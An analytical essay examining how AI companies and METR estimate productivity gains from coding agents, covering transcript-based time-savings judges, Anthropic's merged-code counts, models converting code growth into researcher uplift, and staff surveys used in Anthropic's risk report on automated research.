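In an invented example, an engineer asks one agent at 9:03 to fix a crash on empty data files, and at 9:06 she asks another to write a filter that removes duplicate pages. Both messages fall in the window from 9:00 to 9:10. She types again in the windows starting at 9:20, 9:40, 10:10, 11:00 and 11:40, for a total of six windows, or 60 minutes. The judge estimates one hour for the crash and three hours for the filter. She also rejects a plotting script and has an agent update its own instructions, and both count as zero. Her factor for the day is 240/60, or 4.

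Counting windows gives only a rough measure of her time. If she read the filter's code from 10:20 to 10:50 without typing, the method misses those 30 minutes, and her factor should be about 2.7. A ten-second reply at 11:00 counts as ten minutes, which overstates her time. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, found that half of the waits for a user's next message lasted less than 1.4 minutes, but a tenth lasted more than 20.6 minutes. A wait that long always includes at least one full window in which the user typed nothing in that session. The time stamps would be the same whether the user was reading code or having lunch.

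### Seven people and 34 checks

METR's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for day-to-day variation. The central estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, with a median of 3.9.

The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents running at once on active days. He writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, then sometimes lets agents run for one to three hours or more while he starts other sessions. The other six averaged 1.05 to 1.52 main agents and had factors of 2.1 to 6.3.

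Running several agents tends to raise the factor because each ten-minute window counts once, however many agents are working. This is reasonable if an engineer can handle two jobs in that time. METR's first randomised trial had developers do one task at a time, so it may have missed this benefit. But data from seven people cannot show that running agents in parallel caused the higher factors. Some people's work may divide more easily, and the extra jobs may be less valuable.

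People can also read only so much of what their agents write. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. An engineer who stops reading this output spends less time with AI, but the output can still count as successful, so her time-savings factor goes up.

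METR checked the judge's estimates against 34 human estimates. Four staff members made 26 for their own transcripts, and one made the other eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. On average, the judge was within a factor of two to three of the human estimate. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.83, although with so few pairs the true value could plausibly be between 0.68 and 0.91.

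A high correlation means that the judge can tell long tasks from short ones, but its hours can still be wrong. A judge that doubled every human estimate would have a correlation of 1, and it would also double every time savings factor. METR's judge gave a longer time than the person in most of the 34 cases. The human estimates are also guesses, since nobody repeated the tasks without AI.

METR thinks the method can help distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, which is reasonable for differences this large. But a judge that consistently overestimated by a factor of two would estimate a true saving of 2x as 4x, and averaging over more transcripts would not remove the error.

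### Why the true gain is probably smaller

METR treats each person's factor as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised that person's productivity, partly because the judge gives too much credit. It tends to count work as successful when a user quits without complaining. It also evaluates each transcript separately, so it can credit work that the user undid or restarted in a later session.

The judge also estimates how long a generic experienced engineer would take, while METR's staff usually do work they specialise in. If the filter would take the generic engineer three hours and a specialist only 90 minutes, then for a specialist who spends 45 minutes on it with the agent, the estimated time saving is 4x but the true saving is 2x.

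METR also asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their answers were below the calculated factors. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If METR's staff did the same, the judge was even further off than their answers suggest.

The factor also leaves out everything people do without the agent. METR describes a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings that AI does not speed up. Without AI, her eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours, 16 for the coding and four for the meetings, so her overall gain is 2.5x.

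This calculation uses hours from the day with AI. Suppose instead that she spent four hours coding and four in meetings on a day before AI, and that the mix of work stays the same. The coding now takes one hour, so the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, a gain of only 1.6x.

The 2.5x figure is the natural one to calculate from transcripts, because they record her day with AI. Estimating the 1.6x figure requires knowing how she spent her time before she had the agent, which her transcripts do not show. METR notes that AI could also speed up her other work, for example through a chatbot. Her overall gain could then, in principle, be larger than her coding factor, but METR doubts that this applied to its own staff.

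### Work that people would not have done by hand

Task substitution is harder to correct. METR checked eight transcripts through pull requests and issues, and found that 3.5 of the eight pull requests were work the staff member would not have done without AI. This work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If it had no value, a time-savings factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1.

The largest factor METR reports for a single session is 196. The user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and the judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand. Without an agent, a person might have tried three or four tools and picked one instead of evaluating all 23.

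Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, explain the problem with a demand curve. Let x(t) be the number of tasks of some kind that a person would do if each took t hours. If AI cuts the time per task from t₀ to t₁, the measured saving and the true gain are

measured saving = (t₀ − t₁) · x(t₁)

true gain = ∫ x(t) dt, from t₁ to t₀

The measured saving values every task at the full time it would take by hand, including tasks that the person would never have done if they took that long. The number of tasks of a given kind that people do, x(t), falls as the time per task, t, rises, so the true gain cannot exceed the measured saving. This version of the model assumes that people choose the best use of their time and that an hour saved is always worth the same to them.

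For example, a researcher wants four dashboards to track her experiments, and each is worth one hour of her time. Each would take 20 hours to build by hand, so she builds none. With an agent, each takes half an hour of her time, so she builds all four. The measured saving is 78 hours and the time savings factor is 40. But she spent two hours on dashboards worth four, so the true gain is two hours. If each dashboard had taken 200 hours to build by hand, the measured saving would be 798 hours, and the true gain would still be two.

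These dashboards are "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill give a personal example, in which one of them started building apps for himself once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had reduced the work, but not enough for him to bother. The two authors take this as evidence that the apps had little value relative to the time they would have taken to build.

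Work that nobody did before AI can still be valuable. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in its API by a factor of one thousand. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company had not assigned anyone to spend four years on this, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time, but they might easily have been worth several months. Transcripts can help a judge estimate how long the work would have taken a person, but to estimate its value, somebody would have to find out what the errors were costing the company.

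### Other judges and what they were checked against

Three other organisations have used language models to estimate how long tasks would take without AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, its general chatbot. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that using Claude cut the time by about 80%, a speedup of about 5 times.

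Epoch AI adapted METR's method for pull requests from OpenAI's public Codex repository. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many hours of engineering each session with the company's coding agent, Devin, is worth.

| Study | Source of time without AI | Source of time with AI | Ground truth for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
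| METR | GPT-5, reading shortened transcripts | Ten-minute windows with a typed message | 34 estimates by staff |
| Anthropic | Claude, reading conversations | Claude, reading conversations | Recorded times for 1,000 software tickets |
| Epoch AI | Median of three models, reading merged code | No estimate | None |
| Cognition | An AI agent, reading full session records | No estimate | Users' estimates for 258 sessions |

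Only Anthropic compared its judge with times that people had recorded while working. Claude saw just the title and description of each ticket, and the correlation between the logarithms of its estimates and the actual times was 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. METR and Cognition point out that their judges have higher correlations, 0.83 and 0.74, but those figures measure agreement with people's guesses, which is probably easier than predicting how long a job took. Cognition is probably right that full session records also help.

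A different weakness of Anthropic's test is that the tickets did not come from the conversations in the study. The test also did not check Claude's estimates of how long people spent with the chatbot. Claude cannot observe what happens after a conversation ends. For example, at an 80% saving, a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with AI. If the user then spends 27 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving falls to 50% and the speedup factor falls from 5 to 2.

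Anthropic also uses its estimates to project gains for whole occupations. METR objects that tasks within one category can differ greatly. Claude may translate a particular paragraph five times faster than a person, but people may choose Claude for the translations it speeds up most, so it may speed up the rest of a translator's work much less.

Epoch AI has no record of how long the Codex engineers worked, so it uses 24 hours as the upper limit on a day's work. It had three models estimate how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would take an engineer without AI, then took the median. It divided those hours evenly among the days the contributor committed code for that pull request. For 41 core contributors, 8.2% of the days with such work totaled at least 24 estimated hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2.0% a year earlier.

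The earlier figure represents only about two of 101 days, because the repository had just opened. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline, with about 0.9% of 1,000 days above the limit. The increase from that baseline is even larger and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The exact share, 8.2%, is less certain. The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, but for the typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimates were half as long as they should be, a day estimated at 12 hours of work would really contain 24, and about 25% of days would reach 24 hours. If the estimates were too long, the share would be smaller. A contributor who committed a week's work on one day could also appear to have done more than 24 hours of work that day.

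Even if every estimate were correct, the 8.2% figure could not be converted into a time savings factor. An engineer who completes 16 hours' worth of code in an eight-hour day has doubled her output but is still below the limit. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

Cognition's judge initially erred in the opposite direction from METR's, giving about half as many hours as Devin's users did, so Cognition roughly doubled the judge's estimates. After this correction, about half the estimates were within a factor of two of the users' answers. Cognition argues that errors cancel out when a company adds up many sessions. Random errors do, but if users overestimate how much time Devin saves them, the correction carries their overestimate into every later result. The users in Cognition's video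 interviews knew they were talking to the company that sells Devin, and Cognition acknowledges that this may have influenced them.

Cognition also tested how much information a judge needs. The number of changed lines explained 27% of the variation in users' estimates, on a logarithmic scale, while a judge given the full record explained 54% on a somewhat larger set of sessions. A judge given only the agent's edits fell between the two. Much of the work in a session is investigation that leaves little trace in the final code. Epoch's method is at a disadvantage here because it uses merged code and descriptions of the changes, but anyone can repeat it without a company's private transcripts.

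### How often sessions succeed

A judge can also decide whether an agent did what the user wanted. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge its employees' Claude Code sessions, counting a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

One of these tasks began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

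The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from its users between October 2025 and April 2026. According to a model that read the transcripts, people in software-related occupations had at least partial success in 89% of sessions that produced code. Only 34% of their sessions met the strictest standard, which required full success and hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit.

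The true rate of full success could be well above 34%, because a session can succeed without leaving such evidence. These figures come from a much broader group of users than Anthropic's employees, so they do not directly contradict the 76%. But they show that two reasonable definitions of success can produce very different rates.

A lack of corrections is also weaker evidence of success when people check less. If an engineer used to read every line and now reads only a summary, she will miss some errors she would have corrected before. The measured success rate would rise even if the agent's work stayed the same. Comparing the rate with later bug reports would help rule this out.

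### When the mix of tasks changes

The tasks in the transcripts also change over time. Among Claude Code users in Anthropic's larger study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. The estimated value of the average session, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%.

Such changes could raise a success rate without any improvement in the model. For example, a company's open-ended tasks might consist of crash investigations, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and vague design problems, where it succeeds 20% of the time. If crash investigations go from 20% to 80% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 32% to 68%. The success rate may also fall when a new model is better, because people who trust it may give it harder problems.

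Anthropic warns that its success rates can fluctuate in the short term as workloads change. The mix of tasks would have to change a great deal to produce a 50-point rise, so better models probably explain much of it. Reporting the rate for a fixed mix of task types would show more clearly how much of the rise comes from better models. Anthropic's replay of research sessions avoids the problem more completely because it tests every model on the same moments.

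Time savings factors also depend on the mix of tasks. If the engineer with the duplicate-page filter spends more of next month building dashboards, her factor may rise from 4 to 10 even though her research goes no faster. That rise would mostly reflect her choice of tasks.

### Choosing and testing the judge

When Claude judges Claude's work, it may share the agent's blind spots or favour its style. Epoch AI uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which reduces the influence of any one company's model. The three models agree closely on which pull requests take longer, but they could still share an error, such as overestimating how long people take to write routine code.

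The wording of the instructions also matters, because METR's and Cognition's describe different hypothetical engineers. Anthropic tested small changes in wording on 1,800 conversations and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the estimates. This is good evidence that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be inaccurate.

Replacing the judge with a newer model can also create an apparent trend. If the new judge gives estimates 30% longer than the old one, every time savings factor immediately rises by 30%. A company could detect this by comparing both judges' estimates on the same old transcripts before it switches.

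Judgements about who led a piece of work raise similar problems. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

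More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, so around 64% or more was at the level just below "led". A slightly more generous judge could move much of that work up to "led". It would therefore be more useful for people to check tasks near that boundary than to check obvious cases.

METR proposes comparing its estimates of time savings with a randomised trial. The judge would read transcripts of tasks done with AI and estimate how long each task would have taken without it. Developers would do similar tasks, chosen at random, without AI. If the judge's average estimate were three hours and the developers took two on average, METR would reduce its time-savings factors by a third. The trial would need developers willing to do some of their work without AI, but one trial could correct the factors from thousands of transcripts of similar work.

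## Anthropic's count of merged code and what it implies

A version-control system records every merged line of code, so counting the lines requires neither a judge model nor a guess about how long the work would have taken by hand. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold increase to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output.

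### What Anthropic counted

The 80% is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The choice of definition made an even bigger difference in 2025. In March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share of merged lines at about 50% at that time. If one-off scripts and other useful unmerged code are included, the share was probably closer to 90%.

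Claude can write a large share of merged code without making engineers much more productive. If engineers hand all their coding to Claude and merge as much as before, Claude's share rises to 100% and output stays the same. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very low value.

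The 80% and 8x figures can be checked against each other. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, the other 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's output in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to be typing more code than they used to. If they still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would be 87.5%, and if they wrote less, it would be higher. Anthropic says that its tracing has gaps and that some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools, so 80% is probably an underestimate.

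Anthropic describes the baseline for the 8x in more than one way. Its introduction compares current output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares it with 2024. The main text also says that output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives the same result. Including 2025 raises the baseline because output had begun to climb by then. For example, if engineers in 2025 averaged 1.6 times the old level and each year counts equally, eight times the 2021–2025 average would be about nine times the 2024 level. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

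The 8x figure also depends on who counts as a contributor. According to Kwa, Anthropic's chart counts anyone who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor, so a salesperson who used Claude to add one small tool would count as much as a full-time engineer. The figure understates the growth among engineers if many such people have started to contribute, and overstates it if occasional contributors have stopped, though Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

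Anthropic refers to the "typical engineer", but its figure is a mean: total code divided by the number of contributors. Suppose ten engineers start with equal output. Nine double theirs, and the tenth, who runs many agents at once, merges 62 times as much as before. The mean rises eightfold, although the typical engineer's output has only doubled.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write. Code volume has grown rapidly elsewhere too. GitHub received about one billion commits in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Some of that growth comes from new users, so it is not a per-person figure, but few people would conclude from it that the world's programmers had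 become 14 times as productive.

### From more code to researcher uplift

Kwa treats a researcher's output as the product of two ingredients, code and all her other work:

Y = C^b · W^(1−b)

Here Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code and W is the amount of other work. The exponent b is the share of working time that the researcher spent coding before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. If AI multiplies the code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, the new output divided by the old is

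U = (M·C)^b · W^(1−b) / (C^b · W^(1−b)) = M^b

where U is the researcher uplift. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of people's answers. The uplift depends heavily on this choice. It would be 1.87 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.29 if they spent 70%. It would be below 2 if coding took less than a third of their time.

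The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. They might be complements, so that extra code is worth little unless somebody has time to plan experiments with it and interpret the results. Or they might be substitutes, for example if a researcher can write a program that sorts through results she used to read herself. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low for complements and high for substitutes. The Cobb-Douglas formula corresponds to σ = 1. Kwa tries other values with a more general formula, and two of the results are:

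| Elasticity (σ) | How many times faster coding is | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 2.0 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

These cases divide the working day very differently but give nearly the same uplift. Suppose a researcher used to code for four hours of an eight-hour day. If code and other work are complements, she soon has all the code she can use, so she cuts her coding to about 1.4 hours and spends the other 6.6 on everything else. She still merges eight times as much code because she now codes 23 times faster. Most of the extra code is worth little, but she has more than two and a half extra hours for the work that was limiting her progress.

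If they are substitutes, extra code remains valuable, so she codes for 6.6 hours and uses programs to replace much of her other work. She then needs to code only about five times faster to merge eight times as much. AI speeds up coding less than in the first case, but the extra code is worth more, and at eightfold growth these two effects almost cancel. This is partly luck, because the cancellation is closest when M is about 7.4 and gets much worse far from that value.

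For this reason Kwa prefers code output to coding speed as a starting point. If we knew only that researchers coded eight times faster, the same model would give an uplift of 2.2 for σ = 0.5 and 4.5 for σ = 2. The amount of code they choose to produce is extra evidence of how much they value it.

Eightfold growth in merged code also rules out a strict bottleneck between code and other work. Under such a bottleneck, a researcher who used to spend half her time coding could use at most twice as much code. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster and took up less than 17% of researchers' time.

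All of this assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most valuable research. If they write code for other reasons, the amount of code is a poor measure of its value.

### Longer code and less useful code

AI may use more lines to do the same job. If an engineer would write the filter for duplicate pages in 40 lines and Claude writes it in 73, the count rises by 83% but the filter removes the same pages. Kwa looked for this effect in METR's first trial with open-source developers. Among the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, changes made with AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (between 1.22 and 2.57).

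Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, which implies an uplift of about 2.1. The ends of the interval give 2.6 and 1.8. METR's published analysis, which adjusted for expected task length, found a 47% increase, which would give an uplift of 2.3. Some of the extra lines, such as additional tests, may have been useful. The trial is weak evidence about Anthropic because the developers used models from early 2025.

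Kwa argues from the timing that longer code cannot explain much more than a factor of two of the increase in code per person. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa believes AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period and that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. If so, longer code accounts for little of the growth from 2.5 to 8. But Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the code a few months earlier, so there was still some human code for wordier AI code to replace. Researchers who no longer have time to read what Claude writes may also let its code grow longer.

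Agents also write code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and a web page for following long agent runs. The model partly accounts for such code by treating each additional piece of code as worth less than the one before. It also implies a minimum value for such code. If a researcher can build the diagram 25 times faster with an agent and sensibly decides that it is worth her time, the diagram must be worth at least 1/25 as much as important code that would take as long to write by hand. That minimum is very low, and a large volume of code near it would add little to research.

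AI may also speed up unimportant code much more than important code, where a mistake could ruin an expensive training run. In a version of the model that separates the two, Kwa assumes that the speed-up on important code is the cube root of the speed-up on the rest. For example, a 27-fold speed-up on unimportant code would mean only a threefold speed-up on important code. Eightfold growth in lines then gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, depending on how researchers used to split their coding time between the two. Also adjusting for longer code lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08.

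People may also write code because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes the researcher's coding five times faster, and she likes working with agents so much that she codes for 6.4 hours a day instead of 4. She produces eight times as much code, but her other work falls to 40% of what it was. In the Cobb-Douglas model, her uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.8. If she had kept to four hours, she would have written only five times as much code, but her uplift would have been higher, at 2.2.

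Some evidence suggests that extra code is a weaker substitute for human work than Kwa's estimate requires. In their GitHub study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 between the code arriving at each stage and the human effort there. This is not quite the same quantity as Kwa's σ, but if σ were 0.25 at Anthropic, an eightfold increase in code would, under the model, require coding to have become about 270 times faster and to take up about seven minutes of an eight-hour day. That is absurd, so either code replaces other work more easily at Anthropic than on GitHub, or Anthropic's staff write far more code than would be best for their research.

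Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to revising an estimate so much because of a single metric. Rush calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, only about 2.5 times as much real code remains, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Rush is also less comfortable than Kwa with the uncertainty about which people the count covers.

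That last concern is serious because the formula should be applied to each person before averaging. For the ten engineers in the earlier example, the mean growth in code is 8, but the square roots of their individual growth rates average only 2.1. Anthropic's count also covers the whole codebase, including its products, and Kwa accepts that research would speed up less if the growth were mainly in work unrelated to research.

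The estimate of 2.83 could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI doesn't speed up the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI made that half 1.3 times faster, the uplift would be 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, while Anthropic's research staff reported a median of around 4 in a March survey. Redwood Research had published a low-confidence guess of 1.55 in April. The corrections for longer code, trivial code and uneven growth would each lower the estimate, and they multiply together, so an uplift between about 1.6 and 2.5 has better support than 2.83.

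### How good the code is

If Claude's code were much worse than the code it replaced, even these adjusted figures would be too high. Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence that Claude's code works, Anthropic reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago. Its only evidence on the second standard is staff opinion. Many staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agree. These opinions are weaker evidence than METR's study, in which open-source maintainers judged human and AI code without knowing which was which.

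Anthropic also tested the Claude reviewer that now reads every proposed change. In a trial on old changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. This is good evidence that automated review is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But it provides little information about the quality of the code Claude writes. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a reviewer could catch every bug by flagging every change.

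The increase in code makes catching a third of the bugs less reassuring. If engineers merge eight times as many lines at the same rate of serious bugs per line, and the reviewer stops a third of those bugs, 5.3 times as many reach users as before. To keep the number reaching users constant, the rate per line would have to fall by about 81%. The rate may well have fallen, if only because wordier code has fewer bugs per line, but Anthropic does not give it.

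The 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 are stronger evidence that its code works, because the errors they targeted almost disappeared. The estimate that a person would have needed four years is reasonable, since that is about 900 working days, or a little over a day per fix, for someone tracing bugs in other people's code. Bug fixes are often short, so this work may have added very little to the count of merged lines.

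In a later project, described in *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*, Wang, Attard and G. (2026) set out in August 2026 to speed up the parts of claude.ai and its desktop app that make up 95% of user activity. The time before a user could type on a newly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55 at the 75th percentile, meaning that three quarters of page loads took no longer than this. The time to start a new Claude Code session fell from 0.8 seconds to 0.3. The work took more than 3,000 changes, with no reported rollbacks, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*.

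So thousands of quick changes can produce a real improvement without obvious damage, at least when a program can measure the goal. But a faster web page doesn't advance AI research, and the changes that made it faster count towards Anthropic's merged code just as much as changes to its training software.

### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

With computing power held constant, the research speed-up in Greenblatt's rough model is the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. Kwa uses this to convert the uplift of 2.83:

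2.83^0.55 = 1.77

Doubling the pace of research and development would take an uplift of about 3.5, since 3.5 to the power 0.55 is roughly 2.

Kwa says this is probably why Anthropic could merge eight times as much code and still say, in April 2026, that it was well short of doubling its pace. But Anthropic's statement was about the overall pace of its AI progress, and Redwood Research attributes about a third of that progress to larger training runs. An uplift of 2.83 would then make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace would require an uplift of around 5.3. Anthropic's statement is therefore even easier to reconcile with the code count than Kwa suggests.

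The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement rather than a measurement. Here is how much faster research and development would go with it and with Greenblatt's two alternatives:

| Researcher uplift | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Rush's adjustments) | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| 2.1 (adjusted for longer code) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 2.83 (unadjusted) | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 |

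Uncertainty about the exponent matters about as much as uncertainty about the code. Doubling the pace of research and development takes an uplift of 2.7 if the exponent is 0.7, but an uplift of 10 if it is 0.3.

Other models of AI progress differ even more. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model requires an uplift of about 8 to double overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. If that means ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, the exponent in Greenblatt's model would have to be about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts this and asks Anthropic to publish its reasoning.

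*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and leaves labour out of its equation entirely. In the model, better algorithms come from spending computing power on experiments, so taken literally, it implies that faster researchers would not speed up progress. The omission may just be a simplification, since the model is meant for forecasting what happens when growth in computing power slows. But it shows that researchers can build a reasonable-looking account of past progress without giving labour a separate role. Staff and computing power have tended to grow together at AI companies, which makes it hard to tell from past data how much each contributed.

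A company's pace can also rise much more than its research speed-up, because the speed-up leaves out growth in computing power. Kwa puts that growth at threefold a year. With the 0.45 exponent that Greenblatt gives to computing power, this is enough to multiply the combined research input by about 1.6 each year. Kwa therefore finds the situation alarming even if AI by itself has not yet doubled the pace.

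### Counts since June

Anthropic's newer figures are larger and harder to interpret. In an October article about its code storage systems, Anthropic (2026) reported an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September, roughly a twelvefold increase in four months.

The September figure seems to be for the busiest day. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Daily merges rose about sevenfold from May to early September. Between late May and mid-July, Anthropic replaced ordinary pull requests with change requests in a new review system called Antique. If the new system encourages people or agents to submit smaller changes, the count would rise even if the amount of code stayed the same. Neither figure is adjusted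 for the number of engineers.

Other measures of activity have risen at different rates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test jobs at the company grew 25-fold in six months. Someone who wanted a large or a small number could pick a count that gives it, and none of these counts measures the value of the work.

At this level, the result of Kwa's formula also depends much more on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. By mid-August the company was merging over 10,000 changes a day, four times as many as in May. If the size of the changes and the number of contributors had stayed the same, code per person would have been about 32 times the 2024 level. The formula then gives an uplift of 3.6 for complements and 9 for substitutes, compared with 2.75 and 2.91 in June.

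Even an uplift of 3.6 would roughly double the pace of research and development with Greenblatt's exponent. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, did not believe AI had doubled the pace of its research. Smaller code changes, more contributors or a lower exponent could each explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that much of the new code does little for research. Anthropic now writes that coding is no longer what limits its research. If that is right, further growth in merged code will be an even poorer guide to the pace of research.

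## Staff surveys as evidence of acceleration

A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic began relying heavily on their answers in early 2026, when its automated tests stopped being useful for ruling out capabilities. If a model failed at tasks an entry-level researcher could do, Anthropic could safely conclude that the model couldn't do that researcher's job. But a model that passes may still be unable to do the job, because the tests cover only a small part of it.

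Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal suite of research tests. On another suite, based partly on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects, the model scored 0.613, above the threshold of 0.6. The suite's designer had set that threshold as the score below which Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

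Logs could not settle the question of acceleration either, because neither the growth in merged code nor the time savings in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) measure the value of the work. Surveys take less work than log analysis, and a company can run one before anyone outside has used the model.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

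Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff, mainly about whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, so this one included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which it defined as a better than 50% chance. Staff said that the model could not manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and knew too little about the company to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The mean was 152%, according to the model's system card, as quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026).

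These answers are compatible, because a tool can double a researcher's output without being able to replace the researcher. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

### METR's objections

One of the most serious criticisms in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%. All 16 respondents could have thought there was a 40% chance of the model replacing entry-level researchers within three months, and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A chance that high would be hard to reconcile with a very low risk.

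METR also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately, because the developers in its first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. It was especially sceptical that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had used only briefly.

The survey's wording may have led staff to give lower answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a safety level that would require stricter safeguards, and told staff that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue.

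Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only with people who gave higher answers can bias a result even without pressure. Suppose two people mistake the question for an easier one and answer yes, while two others mistake it for a harder one and answer no. Contacting only those who answered yes corrects their mistakes but not those of the people who answered no.

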